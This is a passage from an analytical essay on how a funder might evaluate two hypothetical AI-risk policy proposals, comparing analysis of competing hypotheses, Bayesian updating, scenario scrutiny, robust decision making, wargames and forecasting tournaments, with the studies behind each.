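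Next, the analyst lists the evidence, including assumptions and anything that ought to be visible but isn't. Third, the analyst draws up a table with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side, then works along each row, marking whether the evidence is consistent with each hypothesis (C), neutral (N), inconsistent (I) or strongly inconsistent (II). The evidence and the bracketed numbers below are invented. The numbers, which are not part of the basic method, give the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true.

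| Evidence about the government | Keeps to the licence | Cheats in secret | Leaves openly |
|---|---|---|---|
| It praised L in public | C (0.9) | C (0.9) | C (0.9) |
| It lets inspectors into its declared data centres | C (0.9) | C (0.8) | I (0.3) |
| It bars inspectors from military sites | I (0.4) | C (0.8) | C (0.6) |
| It has bought more AI chips than its declared data centres can hold | I (0.3) | C (0.6) | N (0.5) |
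| It kept an earlier arms treaty for twenty years | C (0.8) | I (0.4) | II (0.1) |
| ACH score | −2 | −1 | −3 |

In the fourth step, the analyst deletes evidence that doesn't help distinguish the hypotheses. This includes the public praise, because a government would praise L whatever it planned to do. Heuer compares such evidence to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but not which illness they have.

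In the fifth step, the analyst scores each column by counting only the contradictions, with −1 for an I and −2 for a II. The hypothesis with the fewest contradictions is the most likely, so in this example the analyst tentatively concludes that the government will cheat in secret.

The analyst next checks how much the conclusion depends on one or two items. If the extra chips turn out to be for a data centre that hasn't opened yet, compliance and cheating tie at −1. Finally, the analyst reports the likelihood of every hypothesis and lists future events that would change the picture, such as unexplained electricity use near a military base. Heuer insists that the count is only a rough ranking and that the analyst has to make the final decision.

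### Where ACH departs from Bayes' theorem

Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for changing a probability in the light of evidence. The analyst starts with a probability for each hypothesis before seeing the evidence, multiplies it by the probability of seeing each item if that hypothesis is true, and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. (Multiplying like this assumes that the items are independent of one another once we know which hypothesis is true.)

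Leaving out the public praise, the bracketed numbers multiply to 0.0864 for compliance, 0.1536 for cheating and 0.009 for leaving. If the three hypotheses start out equally likely, cheating has a probability of 62% and compliance 35%, and ACH gives the same order. But suppose that, among governments that signed similar treaties, 70% complied, 10% cheated and 20% left. These starting frequencies are called base rates. With them, the calculation becomes:

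- compliance: 0.7 × 0.0864 = 0.0605
- cheating: 0.1 × 0.1536 = 0.0154
- leaving: 0.2 × 0.009 = 0.0018

After rescaling, the probabilities are 78% for compliance, 20% for cheating and 2% for leaving. The most likely hypothesis has changed even though the evidence is the same. The usual ACH procedure has no step for base rates. An analyst could add them as another row, but a mark of −1 or −2 can't adequately represent a sevenfold difference. Heuer's chapter suggests replacing the marks with the probability of seeing each item of evidence under each hypothesis, which would supply everything Bayes' theorem needs except the starting probabilities.

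Counting only contradictions also ignores how strongly the evidence supports each hypothesis. A hypothesis with four strongly supporting items and one strong contradiction scores −2, and ranks below a hypothesis with almost nothing in its favour and one mild contradiction. Heuer focused on contradictions because anyone can collect a long list of evidence consistent with a reasonable hypothesis, whereas a clear contradiction is harder to find and more informative. That is true of a claim such as "all swans are white", which one black swan refutes. But few claims about governments can be refuted by a single observation. For example, an odd purchase of chips doesn't refute the claim that a government will comply.

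The marks are also coarse, so analysts who barely disagree about the evidence can reach different conclusions. Three analysts might agree that five items count mildly against compliance and three count more heavily against cheating. All of them score compliance at −5. The first marks all three items against cheating as II, the second marks two as II and the third marks none as II, so their scores for cheating are −6, −5 and −3. The first finds compliance more likely, the second has a tie and the third finds cheating more likely.

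### Trials of ACH

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested the technique (ACH) on fifty analysts at a UK intelligence organisation. They assigned half at random to take a half-day course in ACH and then use it. The other half worked however they liked and took the course afterwards.

The analysts had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew that the tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the region's population. They also had twelve clues about the man, such as his languages and whether he had a job, and knew how common each trait was in each tribe. Bayes' theorem, with the clues treated as independent, gives chances of 8%, 15%, 46% and 31% that he belonged to each tribe, in the same order. Unlike the question about L, this one had a right answer that the researchers could calculate.

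The analysts who used ACH produced more thorough written work. Of the 25, 23 listed all twelve clues, compared with 17 of the 25 in the other group, and 15 tested whether their conclusion depended on a few items, compared with 1. But the two groups chose the right tribe about equally often (36% with ACH, 33% without), and only three of the analysts who used ACH used the base rates, compared with 13 of the others.

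Most of them didn't follow the scoring rule either. Only five counted contradictions alone, while 19 added up the evidence on both sides. The trial therefore shows what happens when analysts learn ACH and then apply it in their own way, which is also what a foundation would get. In 9 of the 25 cases, the analyst's final conclusion didn't match the judgements in their own matrix. Dhami and colleagues found no such mismatch among the 16 untrained analysts whose working they could check.

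The analysts also gave a probability for each tribe. The man could belong to only one, so the four numbers should have added up to 100%. On average, they added up to 154% in the untrained group and 177% in the ACH group. The analysts' probabilities differed from the correct ones by an average of 21 percentage points without ACH and 26 with it. Random numbers would have been off by 33. With so few people, the difference between the two groups could easily be chance, but there is no sign that ACH helped.

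The ACH group was much better at judging how useful each clue was. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the clues' actual usefulness, against 0.17 in the other group. However, ACH users who rated the clues well were no more accurate about the tribe than those who rated them badly, while untrained analysts who rated the clues well did tend to be more accurate. ACH seems to have helped people see which evidence mattered, but its scoring step seems to have kept them from using that knowledge to reach more accurate conclusions.

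Defenders of ACH can object that real problems don't come with exact percentages. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, partly addressed this objection. They gave 227 Canadian graduates six cases in which a graffiti suspect was either a gang member or a street artist. The evidence was a background check with a verdict such as "likely" and claims from two informants, each rated for reliability. Before seeing the cases, participants assigned a probability to each phrase and rating, so the researchers could use Bayes' theorem to calculate what each person should conclude from their own numbers.

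Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) brought no advantage. With or without it, people's answers agreed with their own Bayesian calculation about which explanation was more likely only about 65% of the time, and their probabilities were much too close to 50–50. The cases came in mirror-image pairs, so a consistent person would have given matching answers to both halves. The average mismatch was 22 percentage points with ACH and 18 without it, a small difference on the edge of statistical significance. ACH users also adjusted their scores in response to claims from an informant who was right only half the time, which are worthless as evidence, by about a third as much as for claims from an informant they considered certain.

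Karvetski and Mandel also report an earlier experiment in which people using ACH counted two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent. An analyst could make the same mistake with two newspaper reports about L's secret training sites that rely on the same leak.

The bias that ACH is supposed to cure may be less common among professionals than Heuer thought. When 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets worked through problems designed to reveal their strategy, 66% weighed the evidence on both sides, 19% relied only on supporting evidence and 15% only on contradictions. When the credibility of the evidence changed, nearly all of those who weighed both sides changed their answer, compared with a third of those who relied on contradictions, though there were only nine people in that group.

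Each of these trials gave people the full list of possible answers, so none could detect whether ACH helps a group think of an outcome that nobody had considered. In a real dispute about L, that may be the most useful thing ACH does, for example by making a group consider that a government could comply while its companies move their training abroad.

### The favourable evidence

Stephen Coulthart's dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, is more positive. Drawing on a random sample of more than 2,000 studies, Coulthart found moderate to strong evidence for ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. But he also found that weighing evidence appears to matter more than looking for contradictions, and an experiment with 21 postgraduate students supported this. That is a reason to use the table but not Heuer's scoring rule. Coulthart also found that conflict tends to improve analysis.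 This is compatible with the doubts about devil's advocacy if sincere disagreement helps more than staged disagreement, in which case a foundation should invite someone who really opposes L.

The later trials deserve more weight as evidence on analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). The earlier experiments that Dhami and colleagues describe had 24 to 27 participants each, and most focused on whether people favoured their first hypothesis rather than whether they got the answer right. Mandel worked on both of the main critical trials, so independent results are important. Karvetski and Mandel cite one, by Martha Whitesmith, in which ACH again failed to reduce confirmation bias.

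RAND's assessment also mentions two experiments with military intelligence analysts, published in 2000. Structured hypothesis testing clearly improved accuracy in one and had little effect in the other. Artner and colleagues read 63 intelligence papers from 2013 and 2014 and found signs of structured techniques in 18. Those papers generally covered a wider range of outcomes, while the others tended to assume that current trends would continue. Covering more outcomes would be an advantage in a proposal about 2060. But Artner and colleagues knew which papers had used the techniques, and they judged them by the agencies' standards for good analysis without checking whether the forecasts came true. Better analysts may also be more inclined to use the techniques, which could explain some of the difference.

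Many analysts don't use structured analytic techniques. In Coulthart's survey of 80 analysts at one agency, a third said they never did. Training and belief in the techniques' value affected whether analysts used them, but time pressure had no detectable effect.

### Correcting the numbers afterwards

In the trial with the four tribes, adjusting the analysts' probabilities arithmetically did more for accuracy than ACH. The researchers took each analyst's four probabilities and found the nearest set that added up to 100%. For example, an analyst who gave 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, a total of 120%, would get 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This correction cut the average error by 35%, from 23 percentage points to 15. Dividing each number by the total did slightly better, with an error of 13. Averaging the corrected answers of all fifty analysts cut the error by 61%, to 9. Groups of three gained most of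 the benefit of averaging.

These gains are less impressive than they look, because much of the improvement came from removing wild numbers. Even after correction, the typical analyst did no better than someone who ignored every clue and gave each tribe 25%, which would have produced an error of 13.5 points. But averaging did bring out some real knowledge. As the researchers averaged more analysts' estimates, the ranking of the tribes moved steadily closer to the correct one, which didn't happen when they averaged random numbers.

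The same correction works on forecasts that nobody can check before 2060. Suppose a grader gives the catastrophe an 8% chance if the world adopts L, and also gives a 6% chance of one caused by AI, 3% of one caused by an engineered pandemic and 2% of one caused by anything else. If a catastrophe can have only one main cause, the parts should add up to the total, but they add up to 11%. The nearest consistent set of numbers spreads the 3-point gap evenly over all four, raising the total to 8.75% and lowering the parts to 5.25%, 2.25% and 1.25%.

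A foundation could make this correction in a spreadsheet for every grader. It could also return the inconsistent numbers and ask the grader which one to change, which would show where the confusion lay. But a grader's numbers can be consistent and still wrong, and the correction does not remove a bias that the whole panel shares.

### Scoring a proposal on its reasoning

Karvetski, Tetlock and other researchers later used software to analyse the written reasons that forecasters give for their predictions. The forecasters ranged from casual online workers to superforecasters, who had the best records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The better forecasters more often weighed opposing considerations against each other and tried to combine them. They also referred more often to how frequently similar events had happened, the base rate that ACH leaves out. Training and teamwork, which make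 forecasts more accurate, also made people's explanations more like those of the better forecasters.

The quality of forecasters' written reasoning is some evidence of their accuracy. But these forecasters were answering questions that would resolve fairly soon, and they had less to gain from impressing a reader than people who write strategy proposals do. If a foundation gave marks for discussing opposing views, applicants would add a section on them, which a language model can write in seconds.

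Thorough written work can mislead a grader about the accuracy of a judgement. In the trial with the four tribes, a grader scoring the analysts' written work for thoroughness would have rated the ACH group much higher because it listed more of the evidence and tested its conclusions, yet the two groups were about equally accurate. Marcoci and colleagues' raters agreed fairly well on the quality of intelligence reports, but they were applying standards of this kind.

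Consistency was a better sign of accuracy. Four of the five analysts who applied their own scoring rule in the same way to every clue chose the right tribe, compared with 9 of the 29 who didn't. Five people are too few to prove much, but Karvetski and Mandel cite larger studies in which people whose probabilities were consistent with one another tended to forecast more accurately. For L and D, a grader could check whether each proposal gives a base rate for similar treaties or funds, whether its probabilities add up, and whether the reduction in risk it claims follows from them. An applicant can still invent the inputs, but a grader can see which numbers to dispute.

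## What does testing a proposal against imagined futures show?

The estimates for a proposal can be consistent even if the plan would fail in its second year. L's supporters might carefully estimate how much risk it removes without asking what a company would do after a government refuses it a licence. One way to find such gaps is to imagine that the proposal has been adopted and work out what happens next. Analysts do this by writing one detailed story, by running the proposal through thousands of futures on a computer, or by having people play the governments and companies involved.

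### Writing the plan out as a story

In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project, best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how advanced AI might arrive, calls on anyone proposing an AI policy to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. Unlike a pre-mortem, which assumes failure and works backwards, the scenario starts when the policy is adopted and works forwards. At every step the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. Readers then change one assumption at a time, supposing for example that a chief executive secretly wants to be a dictator, or that China has time to build its own chip industry.

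A story about L might begin with forty governments signing it in 2027. In 2028 a company splits one large training run into ten, each just below the size that requires a license. Inspectors close that loophole, so in 2029 a country outside the treaty offers the company cheap electricity and no inspections. The company would gain by accepting, so the world isn't in equilibrium until the company moves or something stops it. L's author now has to add a rule on exporting chips or explain why no company would take the offer.

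The AI Futures Project describes several proposals that fail. Some people want democratic, multinational development of AGI (AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task), but may have nothing more specific in mind than that democracy is good. Others would retrain workers, as governments did in earlier waves of automation, but once AI does all office work and has solved robotics, it can do the new jobs too. A plan to beat China to AGI leaves open what the winner would do with a year's lead. People who propose a treaty can forget that its members, who would otherwise be racing, will probably look for ways out.

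Legal liability for AI companies fails in a different way. Suppose a company has an AI that speeds up its research fifty-fold, can't tell whether the AI is safe, and has a Chinese rival two months behind. The threat of a lawsuit would hardly affect what it does next. The group concedes that liability might still help with other problems, such as criminals misusing AI. For a modest policy like that, it suggests finding a scenario in which the policy matters, then asking how likely that scenario is and how far the writer had to depart from the expected course of events to reach it. D's supporters could do the same with a scenario in which the stockpiles arrive just in time.

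The group caught a mistake of its own this way. While writing a scenario in which the United States and China pause AI development, its members realised that much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist yet. They went back and added a crash programme to build it.

They see a plausible scenario as a minimum requirement, like the blueprint a building firm submits with its bid. They also note that a story takes longer to read than a list of principles and doesn't show which details matter or how confident the writer is in each. Writing one can make people more confident even while they are still confused about the parts they skipped. They consider anchoring, or sticking too closely to one imagined future, the biggest risk, so they advise writing several. A reader's comment under the post adds that leaders don't always follow their country's interests, which makes the equilibrium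 question less useful than it looks.

### Imagining an event makes it seem likelier

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) describes asking 97 students, before the 1976 US presidential election, to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. A Carter win seemed more likely to the students who had imagined it than to those who had imagined a Ford win. In later experiments, people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested came to think that event was more likely to happen to them.

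Adding details should make a story less probable. If a story about L has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the ones before, the whole story has an 11% chance. But a reader can picture the ten-step version more easily than a bare statement that the treaty will work.

Vivid stories can also change what people support. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a language model helps people write about their own lives after a policy failure. They compared it with an expert's story on the same subject in two experiments with about 1,900 people in total. Writing a personal story about a cyberattack on satellites raised overall support for satellite security by 0.54 standard deviations more than reading the expert's story. For cuts to science funding, the gain was only 0.16, perhaps because people already had firmer opinions. In both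 experiments, the risk felt closer to the participants' own lives.

Ashkinaze and colleagues measured closeness and support immediately after the task and didn't ask how probable the events were. Their results still matter for a foundation, because a grader could come to favor D after reading a gripping account of an outbreak without learning anything about whether D would help. But some participants rejected the science story because they found one detail, a 14-month wait for a specialist, hard to believe.

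The bias may be weaker when people consider several futures. Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, discuss the theory that writing narratives in a planning exercise inflates the probabilities people give. Three experiments by another team and one of their own didn't find this effect. According to Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020), anchoring is more likely when planners rely on a single scenario. It is safest to collect each grader's probabilities before they read any story, just as marks are collected before a panel discussion.

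### A good story for any proposal

A skilled author can write a scenario that flatters almost any proposal, and language models have made this easy. If so, a plausible success story is weak evidence for a proposal, though the lack of one may still be informative. Suppose authors could write such a story for 95% of good proposals and 80% of bad ones. A funder who is 50% confident in a proposal should rise to only 54% after reading one, but fall to 20% if the author can't produce one.

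The test becomes harder to pass if opponents write the futures and the author has to say how the proposal would cope. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of good proposals and 40% of bad ones pass. A funder who was 50% confident that a proposal was good should then be 67% confident after it passes. But opponents can cheat too, by writing a disaster for any proposal they dislike.

One way to limit bias is to have people with no stake in the proposal write the futures. The UK's Government Office for Science built the five scenarios in *AI Scenarios 2030* for testing policies, and left out any action by the UK government so that they wouldn't favour a particular policy. The Brussels think tank CFG brought together independent experts to criticise drafts of its AI scenarios. Even with these steps, a belief that everyone involved shares can still bias the scenarios.

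Supporters and opponents could also write stories from the same starting point and look for the first event on which they differ. For L, the stories might first differ on whether a country outside the treaty offers to host unlicensed training. Forecasters can work on the question of whether any country will do that by 2030, and Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI strategy, recommends using scenarios to find such questions.

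### From four futures to thousands

Scenario planning explores several possible futures to prepare for them, whereas scenario scrutiny tests and improves one plan. Government agencies in the United States and France began using scenario planning in the 1950s. A common method is to choose two important uncertainties, take the extremes of each, and describe the four worlds that result from combining them. For L, the uncertainties might be whether dangerous AI needs enormous training runs and whether the great powers cooperate.

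How a request is worded affects which futures people write. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, 2025) reports an experiment in which people asked for "plausible" outcomes picked values no more extreme than those picked by people asked for "probable" ones. People asked for "surprising" outcomes picked more extreme values. A foundation that asks for plausible futures for L may therefore get variations on the future everybody expects.

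Four worlds are easy to think through, but adding uncertainties quickly makes the number unmanageable. Convergence Analysis describes one study of EU competition law whose factors combine into 486 futures, and another on AI risk whose 14 factors combine into more than 15 million. The larger study used a computer to group experts' survey answers into four scenarios, which are only as good as the experts' forecasts.

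Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and others developed at RAND, uses a computer to test a proposal against many imagined futures. The analyst builds a model of the proposal's effects, runs it with thousands of combinations of inputs, and looks for the conditions in which the proposal misses its goal. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, call this search scenario discovery. The analyst then changes the proposal to cope with those conditions and runs the model again.

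Here is a toy version for L. Suppose that the share of dangerous training L stops is the product of three numbers:

- the share that takes place in runs above the licensed size
- the share of those runs in countries that have joined
- the share of unlicensed runs in those countries that inspectors catch

Nobody knows these numbers, so the analyst lets each vary from 50% to 100% and sets a goal of stopping at least half of the dangerous training. L meets the goal in about 27% of the futures. When inspectors catch fewer than 60% of unlicensed runs, it meets the goal in only about 2% of them. If L also funded better detection, so that inspectors always caught at least 90% of unlicensed runs, it would meet the goal in about 54% of the futures.

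The 27% is useful for showing which weakness to fix. It isn't the probability that L will work, because the analyst spread the inputs evenly without any reason to think the values were equally likely. The model also can't reveal a failure that its builder left out, such as a country leaving the treaty after an election.

### Average score or largest regret?

Robust decision making often compares options by regret, the gap between an option's score in a given future and the best score any option gets in that future. The table gives invented scores out of ten for how much L and D would lower the risk of the 2060 catastrophe.

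| Future | L | D | L's regret | D's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI needs huge runs and most countries join L | 10 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Small runs become just as dangerous | 1 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Huge runs still matter but several countries stay out | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Mean | 5.67 | 5.33 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Largest regret | | | 4 | 3 |

L has the higher mean score, but D's largest regret is smaller, so a funder who wants to avoid the worst mistake in hindsight would choose D.

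Taking the plain mean treats the three futures as equally likely. If their probabilities are p₁, p₂ and p₃, L has the higher expected score when 3p₁ + 2p₃ is greater than 4p₂. If the other two futures are equally likely, D overtakes L once the chance of dangerous small runs passes about 38%, which isn't far above the one in three implied by the plain mean. The mean also depends on how the analyst divides up the possibilities. If the analyst splits the small-run future into one where companies lead and one where governments do, with the same scores in each, the means become 4.5 for L and 5.25 for D.

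Comparing proposals by their largest regret requires no probabilities, and splitting one future into two doesn't change the result. But a very unlikely future can decide the result if it produces the largest gap. The result can also depend on an option nobody would pick. For example, a third proposal that scores 2, 2 and 10 in the three futures would have the lowest mean of the three, but it would raise the best score in the last future to 10. D's largest regret would become 6 while L's stayed at 4, so L would now win even though neither proposal's scores had changed.

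Under either rule, the scores come from a panel or a model, and panels disagree by more than these small margins. If one grader persuaded the panel to give L a 2 instead of a 1 for the small-run future, the original two proposals would tie on largest regret. A foundation should vary every score by a point or two before it trusts the ranking. It could also look for options that do reasonably well in every future. CFG's *AI preparedness* lists twenty policies for Europe that the think tank judged to perform well in all five of its scenarios.

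### Playing it out

In a wargame, different people decide what each government does, whereas the author of a written scenario decides for all of them. To test L, an organiser might assign players to three governments, two AI companies and the inspectors. Each turn covers a year. The players choose their moves in private, and a referee decides what happens, sometimes with dice. The AI Futures Project, which runs such exercises, says they produce scenarios roughly in equilibrium because each player pursues the goals of their role. A player whose company would profit from moving abroad will probably think of it, even if L's author didn't.

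The same game could end differently if it were rerun. If L survived to 2035 in seven games out of ten, the true survival rate for games of that kind could reasonably be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Even an exact rate would apply only to games with these players and this referee, who probably don't behave like heads of government in a crisis.

Games may be better at finding out what people's advice depends on. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of RAND exercises in which players advised the US government just after the arrival of AGI. Their recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures. The report records what participants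 recommended, but doesn't test whether following their advice would have turned out well.

### Do better decisions follow?

Much of the case for scenario planning is testimony. Its most famous success is the oil company Shell, which began using scenarios in the late 1960s and coped well with the sudden rise in oil prices in 1973, but we can't tell how Shell would have done without them. Frith and Tapinos (2020) observe in *Opening the 'black box' of scenario planning through realist synthesis* that most of the literature asserts that the method works and rarely demonstrates it. In the European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward*, RAND researchers who reviewed 52 evaluations also found a shortage of research on the influence of scenario planning. The claims for testing proposals against scenarios, too, rest on testimony from people who have found it useful.

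In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) studied workshops at a US state transport department, a seaport and a federal agency. Experts judged investments over a thirty-year horizon before and after working with scenarios. At the seaport, each expert first worked through a single scenario. Among the judgements that then changed, 63% of those about investments useful in that scenario became more favourable, compared with 47% overall. This is consistent with anchoring, though the experts may also have learned something from the scenario.

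After seeing all the scenarios, the seaport experts changed about 70% of their judgements, but their average confidence was still 81%. At the federal agency, the share of recommendations for the least flexible strategy fell from 65% to 50%. The workshops had no control group, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect. A flexible plan isn't always better, since a treaty that is easy to adjust may also be easy to weaken.

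Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, compared two groups of people who had to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery. Both groups used a computer tool, which presented the uncertainty as scenarios to one group and as forecasts to the other. The scenario group more often chose strategies that performed well across the whole range of futures, largely because they paid more attention to the worst cases. This is fairly direct evidence that scenarios change choices in the way robust decision making is meant to, although one of the method's developers helped run the study. Whether the choices were better depends on how much average performance a person should give up for protection against the worst case.

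In December 2015, Wicke, Dhami and colleagues asked forty students in Turkey to write scenarios of what might happen within six months if the government banned Syrian refugees from entering (*Using Scenarios to Forecast Outcomes of a Refugee Crisis*, 2019). The government decided to do this a few weeks later, so the researchers could check the students' predictions. On average, 45% of those in the first scenarios were accurate. Without a comparison group, it is hard to say whether 45% is good. Some of the events might also have happened without the ban, so a correct prediction doesn't mean that the student understood what the policy would change.

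## Does a good short-term forecasting record carry over to distant questions?

Wicke and colleagues could check their students' predictions within months because the ban happened so soon. A foundation could use quick checks like this to choose its graders. It would ask many people to predict events in the next year or two, then give extra weight to the most accurate people's opinions of L and D. The plan depends on whether people who do well on near questions also do well on distant ones.

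### How a tournament works

In a forecasting tournament, the organisers write questions whose answers nobody can dispute, such as "Will at least forty governments have signed L by 31 December 2028?" Each forecaster gives a probability and can change it as news arrives. Once the answer is known, the organisers calculate a Brier score for each day's forecast and average the scores. If L gets its forty signatures, someone who said 30% for the first half of the period and 80% for the second scores 0.49 and then 0.04, or 0.265 overall. Some questions are harder than others, so the organisers compare each forecaster's score with other people's scores on the same question.

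The best evidence on short-range skill comes from tournaments sponsored from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a US agency that funds research useful to the intelligence services. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers to answer questions about world politics and economics. A plain average of their forecasts did much better than chance. The project improved on that average by training people in probability, grouping them into teams, giving more weight to those with better records, and selecting the most accurate 2% as superforecasters. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues put the gain from training at 8–12% and the gain from selecting superforecasters at 25–40%.

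Whether superforecasters beat professionals is less clear. A popular claim is that they outperformed intelligence analysts by 30%. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of the research, calls this a misconception because the comparison used the project's best formula for combining forecasts. The reviewers found surprisingly few studies comparing generalists with experts. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well.

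Most of the project's forecasts looked only one to six months ahead. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote Open Philanthropy's review of long-range forecasts, found a little evidence about longer periods in one of the project's unpublished reports. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were on the right side of 50% roughly as often as they would be by chance. Superforecasters did much better, and about as well as they did 125 days before closing. Muehlhauser thinks this is compatible with accuracy declining fairly slowly over longer periods, but one year is still much shorter than the wait until 2060.

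### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock works with, applied the method to threats to humanity. It recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, mostly on particular threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. They answered 172 questions, some about the next two years and others about 2030, 2050 or 2100.

The tournament ran from June to October and had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, then in mixed teams. In the last stage they read another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts again. The institute offered money for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. For questions about years after 2030, it rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say.

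The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* summarises the results. The table adds forecasts for extinction caused by AI, where the expert figure comes from the AI specialists. Extinction here includes a fall in population to below 5,000 people.

| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity | 20% | 9% |
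| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons, so some of the disagreement probably comes from how dangerous people think the world is in general. Replacing a cautious grader with a pessimistic one might therefore raise the estimated benefits of both L and D.

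Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that hardly anyone changed their mind, even among the most active participants. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when a wrong answer is unlikely to embarrass them. As evidence, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. Those believers also overestimated how worried the other participants were.

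Some participants blamed the format. In comments under the announcement, one said that feedback from teammates often took more than a week, and by then he had forgotten his reasoning. Another wanted calls instead of written threads. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

The superforecasters and AI experts disagreed about more than how soon powerful AI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters who replied put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, and the AI experts put it at 2%. When they were asked to assume that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070, their estimates rose to 1% and 6%, so the experts' estimate was still six times as high.

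Both groups still gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks. So a foundation choosing between L and D may need less agreement on the size of each risk than the table suggests, as long as the groups agree on where more money would help most.

The expert sample was also unusual. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many members of that movement consider extinction from AI a leading concern. People also struggle to express very small probabilities. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction, the median answer was 5% in a version that used percentages and about 1 in 15 million in one that used odds. The two versions also gave different examples of unlikely events, which may have caused much of the gap. An institute employee expected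 a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, but nobody had tested it on them.

### The questions that have been answered

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts were both far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

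The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Individuals failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The median was perhaps slightly better than the no-change formula, but it didn't beat the trend formula.

These formulas did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or about quantities that change slowly. That makes the comparison less useful for the 2060 catastrophe, because the no-change formula would give it a probability of zero.

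Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results that AI systems later achieved. The first three rows cover standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

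These four results weren't independent, because all four depended on language models improving faster than people expected. If they had been, they would have been about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. The evidence is probably closer in strength to a single row, where the experts' probability is two to four times the superforecasters', but it still favours the experts on AI.

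Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology, where they expected too much progress. Superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had forecast $4.50 and experts $3.50. The experts were more optimistic about both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate.

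The institute hoped to use accuracy on the short-term questions to decide whose long-run estimates to believe. But the correlations between people's accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. Short-term skill may still be relevant to distant questions. A real relationship could be hard to see because thirty-eight questions measure skill only roughly and the participants differed little in skill.

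Near questions may also fail to distinguish between forecasters who disagree about distant ones. The participants who worried most and least about AI disagreed strongly about extinction but largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. If both groups make the same prediction about 2030, the outcome can't show which is right about 2100.

### What a known outcome would settle

Forecasts of human extinction from AI by 2100 could be scored in 2100 only if it hadn't happened. In that case, the superforecasters' 0.38% would get a Brier score of 0.0038², or 0.000014, and the experts' 3% would get 0.03², or 0.0009, a difference of about 0.0009. On an everyday question, a forecaster who says 70% about an event that happens scores 0.07 better than one who says 60%, which is about 80 times that difference.

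Bayes' theorem gives a similar answer. The probability of no extinction is 99.62% under the lower forecast and 97% under the higher one. Someone who starts out thinking the two forecasts are equally likely to be right should be 50.7% confident in the lower one if no extinction occurs. They would need about 110 independent questions like this, all ending without a disaster, to become 95% confident.

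The catastrophe that L and D are meant to prevent is more likely, so we would learn slightly more from whether it happens. If there were no catastrophe by 2100, the same undecided person should become about 53% confident in the superforecasters' 9% forecast over the experts' 20%. If there were one, they should become about 69% confident in the experts' forecast.

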